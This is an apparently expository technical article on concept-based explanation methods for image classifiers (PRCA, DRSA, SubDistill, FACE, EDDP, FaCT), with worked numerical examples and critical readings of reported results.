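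This happens because relevance is a product. When the context vector $c$ is the same for every image, the average relevance of a direction $u$ is $(m \cdot u)(c \cdot u)$, where $m$ is the average activation vector. This is largest when $u$ is halfway between $m$ and $c$. In the example, $m = (3, 1)$ is 18 degrees from the grass axis and $c$ is 90 degrees from it, so PRCA's direction is at 54 degrees. The grass axis has zero relevance by itself, but tilting a direction towards it can still increase the average relevance by bringing the direction closer to $m$.

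An image with activations (2, 0) contains only grass, and its output is 0. PRCA's direction still gets a relevance of 0.95, which the remaining direction cancels with −0.95. A heatmap for PRCA's direction alone would therefore highlight the grass as positive evidence.

The second case is more typical because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so any channel that is active at all has a positive average.

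The surplus appears in real networks as well. Chormai and colleagues measured the average relevance of a single direction on images that they had not used to find it:

| | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet-18, LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layer | 11.47 | 17.22 | 6.57 | 1.19 |
| PRCA | 13.63 | 44.69 | 11.29 | 1.39 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 21.81 | −2.22 | 1.04 |
| One channel | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
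| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The first three columns are averages over 50 ImageNet classes, and the last is an average over seven classes of Places365, a collection of labelled scenes. NFNet-F0 is a more recent convolutional network than VGG16.

PRCA has the highest relevance in every column because it optimises for relevance. PCA's poor result in NFNet-F0 is more informative, since the direction with the most activation counted against the class on average. In the ResNet-18, where the method ran on the last block of layers, PCA came close to PRCA, so the advantage of using relevance depends heavily on the network and layer.

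In all four columns, PRCA's single direction also has more relevance than the whole layer. With Shapley values it has 2.6 times as much, so the other directions must add up to about −27. Chormai and colleagues attribute such effects to inhibitory signals in the activations, which PRCA leaves out. These signals may well contribute, but the worked example has none, since grass doesn't affect the output at all. The negative share there arises only because the average activation and the context vector point in different directions. If the context vector were a positive multiple of the activation vector for every image, no subspace could have negative relevance. So a large negative remainder doesn't by itself show that the network found evidence against the class.

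### Recovering a manipulated heatmap

A direction that mixes in some irrelevant activation can still be useful. Imperceptible changes to an image can make its heatmap show something unrelated while hardly changing the prediction. Chormai and colleagues made such changes to 50 images of Tibetan terriers, steering each image's LRP heatmap in VGG16 towards the heatmap of a random image from another class. They then split each manipulated heatmap into the part that passes through PRCA's first direction, learned from ordinary terrier images, and the rest.

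The part from the first direction was closer to the original heatmap than to the false one. The positive relevance in the rest looked much like the false heatmap, while the negative relevance resembled the original with its sign reversed. Adding more PRCA directions brought the false pattern back. In this layer, the manipulation seems to work mostly through directions that matter little for typical terriers. The experiment covers only one class and one layer, and doesn't include an attacker who knows about PRCA and tries to manipulate the first direction too.

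### DRSA: dividing the evidence among several subspaces

PRCA separates a class's strongest evidence from everything else, but it doesn't separate the ball from the players' outfits. DRSA looks for a way to divide the layer into $K$ subspaces that each account for a different part of the evidence.

For each feature vector $n$, DRSA computes the relevance of each subspace $k$ and replaces negative values with zero. The result is $R^+_{k,n}$. The objective then averages twice, first over the $N$ feature vectors and then over the subspaces:

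$$m_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(R^+_{k,n}\right)^2}, \qquad \max_U \; \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sqrt{m_k}\right)^2$$

The average over feature vectors is a root mean square, which gives large values extra weight. A subspace therefore scores higher with high relevance for a few feature vectors than with moderate relevance for all of them. The average over subspaces uses square roots, which reduce the weight of large values, so the score is higher when relevance is balanced across subspaces than when it is concentrated in one.

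Suppose there are two feature vectors, one from a ball and one from a jersey, and each has 4 points of relevance to divide between two subspaces:

| Division | Subspace 1 (ball, jersey) | Subspace 2 (ball, jersey) | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One subspace for each pattern | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2.83 |
| Equal shares | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Everything in one subspace | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 1 |

With ordinary averages, all three divisions would score 2, so DRSA could not rank them. The root mean square ranks the first division above equal shares, and the square roots rank the third one last.

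The search has no closed-form solution like PRCA's, so Chormai and colleagues use an iterative procedure:

1. Take 500 training images of a class and choose 20 random positions in each, which gives 10,000 feature vectors. Compute the context vector for each one, and rescale both sets of vectors to keep the optimisation stable.
2. Start with a random rotation matrix $U$ and cut its columns into $K$ blocks, one for each subspace.
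3. Change $U$ slightly in the direction that increases the objective.
4. This step usually leaves the columns no longer quite orthogonal, so replace $U$ with $U(U^\top U)^{-1/2}$, which makes them orthogonal again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 5,000 iterations.
6. Run the whole search three times from different starting points, keep the result with the highest objective, and sort its subspaces by average relevance.

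This took about ten minutes per class on a single graphics card for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536. The restarts are necessary because the search can get stuck in a solution that small changes don't improve. Three runs don't guarantee the best division, and a different run could return different concepts.

The user chooses the number of subspaces and their dimensions. Chormai and colleagues use four subspaces of equal size in their main experiments, so each has 128 dimensions in a VGG16 layer with 512 channels. Together the subspaces fill the whole layer, including directions that the prediction doesn't depend on. A large activation inside a DRSA subspace is therefore weak evidence that its concept is present, and the subspace's relevance is a better measure.

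Because DRSA sets negative values to zero, it searches only for concepts that raise the class score, and it doesn't penalise a subspace for having negative relevance in some images.

Chormai and colleagues also ran the same search with activations in place of the context vector, to see how much the context vector contributes. In patch-flipping tests, DRSA did at least as well as this version in every setting.

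### The connection to independent component analysis

DRSA is related to independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible, often by maximising kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how much a quantity consists of rare, extreme values. For quantities with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it is the average fourth power minus 3. For example, two such quantities are one that is 1 or −1 equally often, and one that is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2 equally often. The first has an average fourth power of 1 and so a kurtosis of −2. The second has an average fourth power of 4 and so a kurtosis of 1, which means that maximising kurtosis would favour it over the first.

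Chormai and colleagues prove that DRSA reduces to this kind of ICA under four conditions:

- The context vectors equal the activation vectors.
- The activations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every direction, and are uncorrelated.
- Each subspace has one dimension.
- The average over subspaces is also a root mean square.

Under these conditions, the relevance of a direction is the squared activation along it. The objective squares relevance, which gives the fourth power of the activation, and maximising the average of this is the same as maximising kurtosis. DRSA normally uses square roots to balance the subspaces because it doesn't standardise the variance first, and one strong subspace could otherwise dominate.

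*Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis* (2024) explains that independent subspace analysis extends ICA to components with several dimensions. It also warns that because such methods use no supervision, their results are sometimes not uniquely determined. DRSA has some guidance from the class score, but rotating the directions inside a subspace still leaves $U_k U_k^\top$ and the relevance unchanged. The individual directions therefore have no meaning of their own, though the subspace as a whole can represent a concept.

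### Reading the subspaces: six kinds of butterfly

DRSA returns matrices, so a person still has to work out what the subspaces represent. Chormai and colleagues demonstrated this on six butterfly classes from ImageNet: admiral, ringlet, monarch, cabbage, sulphur and lycaenid. Using 125 training images per class, they searched an early layer of NFNet-F0 for eight subspaces shared by all six classes. For each image, the relevance of a subspace is its contribution to the score of the correct class.

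The first step is to match subspaces to classes. A simple average could miss a concept that appears in only some images of a class, for example because the butterfly's wings are closed in the others. The matching rule therefore uses quantiles:

$$Q_{0.75}[R_k \mid \text{class}] > Q_{0.85}[R_k]$$

The right-hand side is the threshold that a subspace's relevance exceeds in only 15% of all the butterfly images. The subspace matches a class if its relevance exceeds this threshold in at least a quarter of that class's images. Suppose the threshold is 3 for some subspace. If its relevance is above 3 in 30 of 100 monarch images, it matches monarchs, even if its relevance is close to zero in the other 70. If all six classes had the same distribution of relevance, only chance could produce a match.

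The rule gave ten matches. Chormai and colleagues then looked at the heatmaps to find out what the subspaces had in common:

| Subspace | Matching classes | Apparent pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | Ringlet, sulphur | Yellow surfaces |
| S4 | Monarch, admiral | White dots |
| S5 | Monarch | Orange and black wing texture |
| S7 | Admiral | Orange pattern on the wings |
| S8 | Ringlet | Dotted wing pattern |

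The three remaining subspaces match the cabbage butterfly, which leaves none for the lycaenid, so DRSA didn't isolate any evidence specific to that class. Eight subspaces may be too few for six classes, or the evidence for lycaenids may be too varied or too similar to the evidence for the other classes.

The network uses white dots (S4) as evidence for both monarchs and admirals, and separates the two with different orange patterns (S5 for monarchs and S7 for admirals). In a plot of the relevance of these three subspaces, monarchs spread out along S4 and S5, admirals along S4 and S7, and the other classes stay near zero. Analyzing each class separately could have found white dots twice without showing that the same subspace was responsible.

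To illustrate a class, Chormai and colleagues choose an image in which all the subspaces matched to that class are relevant. They find the lowest relevance among those subspaces in each image, then choose the image where this value is highest. If one monarch image has relevances of 5 and 1 for S4 and S5, and another has 3 for both, they would choose the second.

The matches describe what the network uses rather than what the butterflies look like, so a lycaenid with white dots would have low relevance for S4 if the dots didn't raise the lycaenid score. The threshold also depends on which classes are compared, so adding more butterflies with white dots could raise it enough to remove a match.

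The names of the patterns are less certain than the matches, because they come from looking at a few heatmaps. In the same paper's zebra analysis, for example, Chormai and colleagues describe the concepts in one place as the zebra's shape, texture and environment. Elsewhere, they describe the four subspaces as the body, the legs, the upper part of the body and other features.

### SubDistill: using relevant subspaces to train smaller networks

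*Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) uses PRCA for knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate a large teacher network. It considers cases where the student needs only a few of the teacher's classes, such as different kinds of truck. Many distillation methods train the student to reproduce the teacher's hidden activations as well as its outputs, but if the student only has to recognise trucks, much of what it copies is useless. The paper's method, SubDistill, copies only the part of each layer's activations that lies in a relevant subspace.

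This application exposed a weakness in PRCA. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues projected the activations of a ResNet-18 onto PRCA's leading directions and tested how well the network could still distinguish kinds of domestic cat. Accuracy rose slowly as they added directions and then levelled off. At first, accuracy was reasonable for only two classes and close to zero for the others. Those two had much larger margins than the rest, meaning the network scored the correct class much further above the highest-scoring wrong class.

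PRCA maximises an average, so if images of one class contribute 10 points along one direction and images of another contribute 1 point along a second, it will rank the first direction higher, even though the network needs both directions to tell the classes apart.

Accuracy returned to its original level only when the subspace included directions with negative eigenvalues. The example with grass and ball suggests a possible reason. If we keep only PRCA's direction, (0.585, 0.811), the outputs for the images (4, 1) and (2, 1), both originally 1, become 2.56 and 1.61, so the output now varies with grass. To recover the ball channel, we also need the other direction, which has a negative eigenvalue.

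SubDistill makes three changes to PRCA. It subtracts the average activation vector from every activation vector, which gives $\tilde{a}$. It replaces the score of a single class with the margin between the teacher's predicted class $j^*$ and the second-ranked class $j^\dagger$:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p(j^* \mid x)}{p(j^\dagger \mid x)}$$

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, for example, the margin is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. The context vector $c$ is now the gradient of this margin with respect to the activations. The last change adds two stabilising terms to the objective. For a single direction $v$, with $g = v \cdot \tilde{a}$ and $h = v \cdot c$, the new objective is

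$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,gh + \frac{g^2}{\beta} + \beta h^2\right]$$

The first term is the relevance, as before. The second rewards directions along which the activations vary, and the third rewards directions to which the margin is sensitive. The solution is still a set of eigenvectors, now of the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{a} c^\top + c \tilde{a}^\top] + \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde{a} \tilde{a}^\top] + 2\beta\, \mathbb{E}[c c^\top]$$

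The expression inside the average equals $\frac{1}{\beta}(g + \frac{\beta h}{2})^2 + \frac{3}{4}\beta h^2$, which is never negative, so no direction can have a negative eigenvalue. With this version, the ResNet-18 regained its original accuracy on cats with only about 100 dimensions.

The number $\beta$ sets the balance between activations and the network's response. Suppose a network distinguishes lynxes from leopards using two channels. The first is 5 or 1 equally often for both animals, and the second is always 3 for lynxes and 1 for leopards. The lynx score exceeds the leopard score by the second channel's activation minus 2, so the margin of the correct class over the other is always 1. The context vector is (0, 1) for lynxes and (0, −1) for leopards. Without centring, the product of activation and context vector would be 3 for lynxes and −1 for leopards. With centring, it is 1 for both,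 which matches the margin.

After centring, the first channel has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 1, so PCA would rank the useless channel first. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues set $\beta$ to the square root of the total variance of the activations divided by the average squared length of the context vectors, which is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ here. The eigenvalues are then 3.6 for the first channel and 7.4 for the second, so the useful channel ranks first. With $\beta = 0.5$, they would be 16 and 7, and the useless channel would rank first again. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method turns into PCA.

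For any $\beta$, the relevance $gh$ is at most half the sum of the two stabilising terms, so it can never account for more than a third of the objective. SubDistill's subspaces are therefore a compromise between geometry and relevance, rather than the most relevant subspaces in PRCA's original sense.

### How much does relevance help the student?

To train the student, SubDistill compares its activations $a_S$ with the teacher's activations $a_T$ inside the chosen subspace:

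$$\mathbb{E}\left\| V(a_S - \mu_S) - U^\top (a_T - \mu_T) \right\|^2$$

The vectors $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the average activations of the student and the teacher, and $U$ contains the directions from the modified PRCA. The matrix $V$ lines up the student's activations with the teacher's, and training adjusts it along with the student. Because $V$ can only rotate or reflect, it cannot make up for a poor match by stretching some directions and shrinking others.

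Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues tested SubDistill in 21 settings with different networks, groups of classes and amounts of training data. It gave the most accurate student in 19 of them. The largest gains came from distilling a wide ResNet-101 into MobileNetV4, a network designed for phones. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, including versions of SubDistill with one part changed:

| Method | Wading birds | Trucks | Domestic cats |
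| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 98.4 | 93.6 | 74.8 |
| Student, copying outputs only | 89.1 | 76.7 | 60.3 |
| Student, best competing layer-wise method | 91.3 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Student, SubDistill | 96.8 | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| SubDistill with a PCA subspace | 96.5 | 88.9 | 75.1 |
| SubDistill with a random subspace | 96.0 | 86.3 | 71.7 |
| SubDistill without centring the student's activations | 93.3 | 83.6 | 69.7 |

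SubDistill clearly beats the competing methods, and its lead on wading birds grows to about ten points when only a quarter of the training data is available. But choosing the subspace by relevance contributes little to this advantage. Over these three tasks and three others on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, the average accuracy is 83.3% with the modified PRCA and 83.2% with PCA. On domestic cats, PCA does two points better. A random subspace gives an average of 81.8%, and leaving out the centring reduces the average to 76.8%.

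PCA may do so well because the images already come from the task. If every image shows a truck, the directions with the most variance probably include many of the differences between trucks. Relevance might compare better with PCA on a broader set of images. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues suggest adjusting $\beta$ for each task.

SubDistill also aims for more than accuracy. On wading birds, its students' LRP heatmaps correlated more strongly with the teacher's than those of students trained with other methods, especially with little training data. In several images, only the SubDistill student still relied on the bird's head and beak, as the teacher did. However, this comparison didn't include the version with a PCA subspace, so the similarity could also come from the centring and the rotation.

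## Can a method that reconstructs activations be made to preserve the prediction?

Methods such as ICE and CRAFT look for a factorisation that reproduces the activations closely, but the rest of the network may respond strongly to what the factorisation leaves out. Bhusal and colleagues tested how much this matters in a ResNet-34. They replaced the activations of its last convolutional layer with a reconstruction from 25 concepts, then ran the final classification step. They used only images the network had originally classified correctly, so any mistakes came from the reconstruction. For the class "train" in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, accuracy on CRAFT's reconstructions was only 40%.

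Reconstruction can also change the class probabilities without changing the predicted label. For English springers, a dog breed, the reconstructions from ICE and CRAFT kept the correct label but shifted the probabilities considerably.

### FACE: a penalty for changing the prediction

Bhusal and colleagues' own method, FACE, keeps non-negative matrix factorisation but adds a second term to its objective:

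$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations of one image crop, $W$ holds the concept directions, and $U$ holds the amount of each concept in each crop. The first term is the usual squared reconstruction error. In the second, $p$ is the network's class probabilities for the original activations and $q$ is its class probabilities for the reconstruction. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

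$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For $p = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, it is about 0.19.

$\lambda$ sets how much the prediction counts relative to the reconstruction. Take the basketball vector from the first section, with 6 units of grass, which has a weight of 0, and 1 unit of ball, which has a weight of 3. Suppose the only other class has a score of 0, and the factorisation can keep only one direction, either pure grass or pure ball. The reconstruction term is 0.5 if it keeps grass and 18 if it keeps ball. But keeping grass lowers the probability of basketball from 95% to 50%, a divergence of about 0.5. FACE would therefore keep ball only if $\lambda$ were above about 35.

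The method runs separately for each class:

1. Cut the images into crops 64 pixels wide and average each crop's activations over all positions.
2. Choose starting values for $U$ and $W$ with a version of singular value decomposition that avoids negative numbers.
3. Adjust $U$ and $W$ by gradient descent, setting any negative entry to zero after each step. The network itself stays fixed.
4. Stop when the objective changes by less than 0.001 between steps.
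5. Rank the concepts by Sobol index, as CRAFT does.

The standard update rules for matrix factorisation don't work here because the penalty depends on the classifier. With 1,500 images, the whole procedure took about half a minute per class on one graphics card.

Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a limit on how far the probabilities can move:

$$\sum_c |p_c - q_c| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

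In the two-class example, the limit is 0.62 and the actual difference is 0.6. FACE's average divergence on ImageNet was 0.220, which gives a limit of 0.66. At that divergence, the inequality guarantees that the top class stays the same only when it leads the next class by more than 66 percentage points. The inequality applies to every other method too, and CRAFT's average divergence of 0.240 gives a similar limit of 0.69.

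Bhusal and colleagues also argue that a small divergence makes the predictions respond almost linearly to changes in the amounts of the concepts. This doesn't follow, because the penalty compares predictions only at the original amounts.

### Results on three datasets

The tests covered ten ImageNet classes, five COCO classes and four classes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The deletion score sets concepts to zero, starting with the most important, and averages the loss of accuracy. The insertion score adds concepts to an empty representation in the same order and averages the accuracy. Sparsity is close to 1 when a few concepts hold almost all the importance. For these three measures higher is better, while for reconstruction error and divergence lower is better. These are the results for ResNet-34:

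| Dataset | Method | Reconstruction error | Divergence | Deletion | Insertion | Sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 | 0.537 |
| | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 | 0.835 |
| | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 | 0.895 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.632 | 0.883 | 0.623 |
| | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.691 | 0.861 | 0.874 |
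| | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.894 | 0.971 | 0.947 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 0.662 |
| | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 | 0.953 | 0.901 |
| | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 | 0.971 | 0.928 |

ICE reconstructs the activations best on all three datasets, but FACE changes the predictions least, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to which method preserves the prediction. FACE also scored best on divergence, deletion, insertion and sparsity in the smaller network MobileNetV2.

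However, the deletion and insertion tests run on the reconstructions rather than the original activations, so a method whose reconstructions lose accuracy has less accuracy left to lose when concepts are deleted. If deleting the top concept reduced accuracy to zero, a reconstruction that starts at 100% would get a deletion score of 0.96 and one that starts at 40% would get 0.38, even if both methods had ranked their concepts perfectly. Part of FACE's lead therefore follows from the earlier finding that its reconstructions keep the correct label.

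The methods also produce different results for which features the network uses. For the CelebA class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept shows hair, ICE's shows the forehead, and FACE's shows facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features, but they have no independent evidence of this. They also didn't test whether people understand FACE's concepts.

### Does the penalty make the difference?

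It is less clear that FACE's lead comes from the penalty. For ImageNet and COCO, Bhusal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-5}$. If both terms of the objective are averages over the data, the reconstruction term is about 0.25 and the penalty is about 0.000002.

They also measured the divergence on ImageNet for a wide range of $\lambda$, and it was 0.302 for every value tested from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$. A weight of $10^{-25}$ is far too small to have any effect, so the weight they chose apparently didn't affect the divergence either. This divergence is also higher than CRAFT's 0.240 and the 0.220 in their main results for what seems to be the same set-up.

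The divergence rose with larger values of $\lambda$, reaching 1.87 at $\lambda = 10^{15}$. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of matching probabilities for 1,000 classes. But giving a penalty more weight can never increase that penalty in the best solution, so the search must have stopped at worse solutions.

The results also depend heavily on the starting values. For the class "golf", random starting values gave a divergence of 1.49 and a deletion score of 0.39, while FACE's usual starting values gave 0.09 and 0.92. This difference in deletion scores is larger than the difference between FACE and CRAFT on any dataset, so the starting values or the search procedure could account for much of FACE's lead.

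Some results do suggest that the penalty helps. Replacing the divergence with the squared difference between class scores lowered the deletion score on ImageNet from 0.891 to 0.824, which shouldn't happen if the penalty has no effect. On CelebA, where $\lambda$ was $10^5$, FACE's divergence was a fifth of CRAFT's. Running the same search without the penalty on all three datasets would show whether the penalty helps.

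### When is a small reconstruction error enough?

The best case for reconstruction alone is a theorem by Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. It limits how far the class scores can move:

$$\text{score error} \le L_g \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

Both errors are root mean squares over the images. $L_g$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$, the part of the network after the chosen layer. It is the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch the distance between two sets of activations. The proof applies this definition to each image and then averages. If $g$ is a single linear layer, $L_g$ is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, so it is easy to compute.

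Bhusal and colleagues seem to contradict this by arguing that a low reconstruction error does not limit how much predictions can change. Their counterexample is a linear layer followed by a fixed gain that multiplies all the scores. A large enough gain can turn any reconstruction error, however small, into a big change in the probabilities.

Both arguments are correct, because the gain is part of $L_g$. Suppose the lynx score is the gain times the first channel, and the leopard score is the gain times the second. The original activations are (1.02, 1.00) and the reconstructed activations are (1.00, 1.02), which are 0.028 apart.

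| Gain, equal to $L_g$ | Limit on the score error | Actual score error | Probability of lynx, original | Probability of lynx, reconstructed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 88% | 12% |

The top label changes in both rows. With a gain of 1, the two classes were already nearly tied, but with a gain of 100, the same tiny error reverses a confident prediction.

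The counterexample applies when we know the reconstruction error but nothing about the network. In a trained network $L_g$ is fixed, so a small enough reconstruction error does keep the scores close to their original values, though how small it must be depends on the network.

Kůr and colleagues measured the score error in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using PCA, NMF, k-means and two kinds of autoencoder with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The score error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final linear layer, and about a tenth one step earlier, where the activations still form a 7 × 7 map. The score error could reach the limit only if the whole reconstruction error lay along the direction to which the final layer is most sensitive, but most of the reconstruction error lies in other directions. In the 7 × 7 map, errors at different positions also partly cancel when the network averages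 over them.

The errors were still large. The score of the predicted class was typically off by about 6 points, which multiplies or divides the odds of the class by about 400 if the other scores stay the same. A valid limit on the error is little help if it is this high. These factorisations used at most 50 concepts for all 1,000 classes, so a separate factorisation for each class should do better.

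Kůr and colleagues tested whether a different final layer could recover the original scores from the same concepts. The replacements they trained reduced the error by about 9% at most, so most of the error seems to come from information that the concepts no longer contain. To recover that information, a method has to change the concepts themselves, which FACE's penalty is meant to do.

The score error also affects the concepts' relevances. When both the reconstruction and $g$ are linear, three common ways of measuring a concept's contribution agree: adding the concept to an empty representation, removing it from the full one, and gradient times input. The contributions and a constant sum to the score of the reconstruction. If the original score is 10, the reconstructed score is 7 and the constant is 0, the relevances sum to 7, and the remaining 3 points are not attributed to any concept.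 MCD accounts for these points by adding a component for whatever lies outside the concepts, but this may attribute some of the score to a component that nobody can interpret.

### Why detecting a concept and writing it take different directions

Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs (EDDP), a method from Doumanoglou and colleagues, does not rely on reconstructing activations. For each concept, it learns one direction that detects the concept in the activations (decoding) and another that adds it to them (encoding).

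The two directions differ because a feature vector also contains other signals, which a detector has to cancel out. Suppose a ball adds an amount $\alpha$ along its encoding direction (1, 0), and the lighting adds an unrelated amount $\beta$ along (1, 1). The feature vector is then $(\alpha + \beta, \beta)$. To recover $\alpha$, we have to subtract the second channel from the first, so the decoding direction is (1, −1).

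Suppose the class weights are (1, 1). Each extra unit of ball raises the score by 1 point, but a step along the ball's decoding direction, (1, −1), leaves the score unchanged. Testing the ball's influence with that direction would therefore wrongly suggest that the ball has none.

EDDP trains one detector per concept on feature vectors from unlabelled images. The detector for concept $i$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means that it is undecided:

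$$y_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x - b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the decoding direction, $b_i$ is a threshold and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The training objective favours detectors that have clear outputs and assign each image position to only a few concepts. It also discourages concepts that cover almost everything or almost nothing.

The encoding direction comes from how the feature vectors vary with the detector's reading $z_i = w_i \cdot x$:

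$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, z_i)}{\mathrm{var}(z_i)}$$

In the ball example, the reading is $\alpha$. The first channel varies with $\alpha$ and the second doesn't, so the formula returns (1, 0). EDDP uses only positions where the detector finds the concept, because concepts that exclude each other would otherwise distort the result. For example, a position that shows a car rarely shows a tree, so the direction for "car" would partly point away from "tree".

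### How the upper network enters the training

So far nothing connects the concepts to the prediction. EDDP connects them through a loss called uncertainty region alignment, which is based on the assumption that if every detector's output for an image is uncertain, the class prediction should be uncertain too. During training, EDDP shifts each feature vector to a point where $w_i \cdot x = b_i$ for all concepts, or as near as possible. It then runs the upper network on the shifted vectors. The loss is lower when the resulting class probabilities have higher entropy, meaning they are more evenly spread.

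The unconstrained shift moves the feature vector to the nearest point where the detector is undecided, while the constrained shift can move it only along encoding directions. Suppose the feature vector in the ball example is (7, 2) and the detector's threshold is 2. The detector's reading is 7 − 2 = 5, so the shift has to reduce it by 3. The unconstrained shift moves the vector to (5.5, 3.5), which leaves the class score at 9. The constrained shift moves it to (4, 2), which lowers the score to 6. In this example, only the constrained shift changes what the network uses.

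The assumption behind this loss may not always hold. A network could have a default class that it predicts when there is no clear evidence, and it would then be confident even when every detector is undecided. The shifted vectors may also be unlike any that the network produces for real images.

### What EDDP finds

An experiment with chess pieces gives the clearest evidence that a concept's encoding and decoding directions differ in practice. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, after adding the text "rook" to half of the rook images. One of EDDP's detectors found the text without any labels. With the text on every test image, accuracy fell from 93% to 34%, because the network classified every piece as a rook. Subtracting the concept along its encoding direction wherever the detector found it raised accuracy to 65% and lowered accuracy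 on clean images by only one point. Subtracting along the decoding direction didn't help.

The true encoding directions are unknown in larger networks, so Doumanoglou and colleagues checked the learned directions by altering images to strengthen a detector's response and recording how the activations moved. For about 90% of the encoding directions in two networks, the movement had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the learned direction.

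They then compared EDDP with plain PCA and NMF in five networks, using images with annotated objects, parts and textures to label the concepts. These are the results for a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with 448 concepts:

| Measure | EDDP, unconstrained | EDDP, constrained | NMF | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision of the detectors | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Positions assigned to a concept | 86% | 86% | 51% | 75% |
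| Influence on predictions | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

EDDP's concepts match human labels much better, but they influence the predictions less. An EDDP version had the lowest influence in four of the five networks, often by just 0.01, and EDDP came first only in VGG16. This is surprising because EDDP uses the upper network to find influential concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that less interpretable directions mix several patterns and so affect more classes. The influence measure counts only how consistently a class probability rises or falls, not how much it changes, so it is a weak guide to which concepts matter most.

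Comparing EDDP with and without the alignment loss gives a more favourable result. In EfficientNet, the number of encoding directions with a statistically significant effect on at least one class was 93 without the loss, 107 with the unconstrained version and 673 with the constrained one. The numbers were 370, 393 and 1,353 in a ResNet-50 trained on videos, but they barely differed in the ResNet-18. The constrained version also includes a term that keeps each decoding direction at a right angle to the other concepts' encoding directions, so the upper network may not account for all of the increase.

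EDDP can also divide a score among its concepts at each image position. For a photograph of a baseball field with a score of 19.7, the contributions left only about 0.3 points unexplained. However, the total includes a correction for imperfect training, which reversed the sign of some concepts' contributions, such as those of sky and wall. The contributions of individual concepts can therefore be unreliable even when they add up to nearly the whole score.

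### Building the concepts into the network

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, remove the gap between the reconstruction and the network by making the network predict from the reconstruction. They insert a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$U = \mathrm{ReLU}(WF), \qquad \breve{F} = VU, \qquad \text{scores} = g(\breve{F})$$

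$F$ contains the original activations, $U$ contains the amount of each concept, and the columns of $V$ are the concept directions. The upper layers receive only the reconstruction $\breve{F}$, so anything the concepts leave out cannot affect the prediction.

The contributions of the concepts also have to add up to the score exactly, even through many nonlinear layers. FaCT therefore replaces the network's ordinary layers with B-cos layers. A neuron in such a layer has a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1 and no bias, and it outputs

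$$(\hat{w} \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat{w}, x)|^{B-1}$$

The cosine factor reduces the output when the input points in a different direction from the weights. For example, if $B = 2$, $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 0)$, the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. Multiplying the weights by 0.6 first gives (0.36, 0.48), and their dot product with $x$ is also 1.8. So for any particular input, the layer is a weighted sum, although the weights change with the input. A series of such layers is also a weighted sum, so each concept's contribution is its amount times its weight, added over all positions.

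The same calculation works from a concept back to the pixels, because the autoencoder's encoder has no biases either. In an image of a school bus, for example, FaCT can show which pixels activated an early-layer concept for yellow and how much that concept contributes to the "school bus" score (4.3%). All classes share the same concepts, so a "wheel" concept can contribute to the scores of several kinds of vehicle.

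Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that these contributions measure importance better than earlier approximate methods, and that people found FaCT's concepts easier to interpret. They also used DINOv2 features to measure whether each concept highlights similar things across images. They subtracted the result for random regions, since concepts found within one class would otherwise score higher simply because the images are similar.

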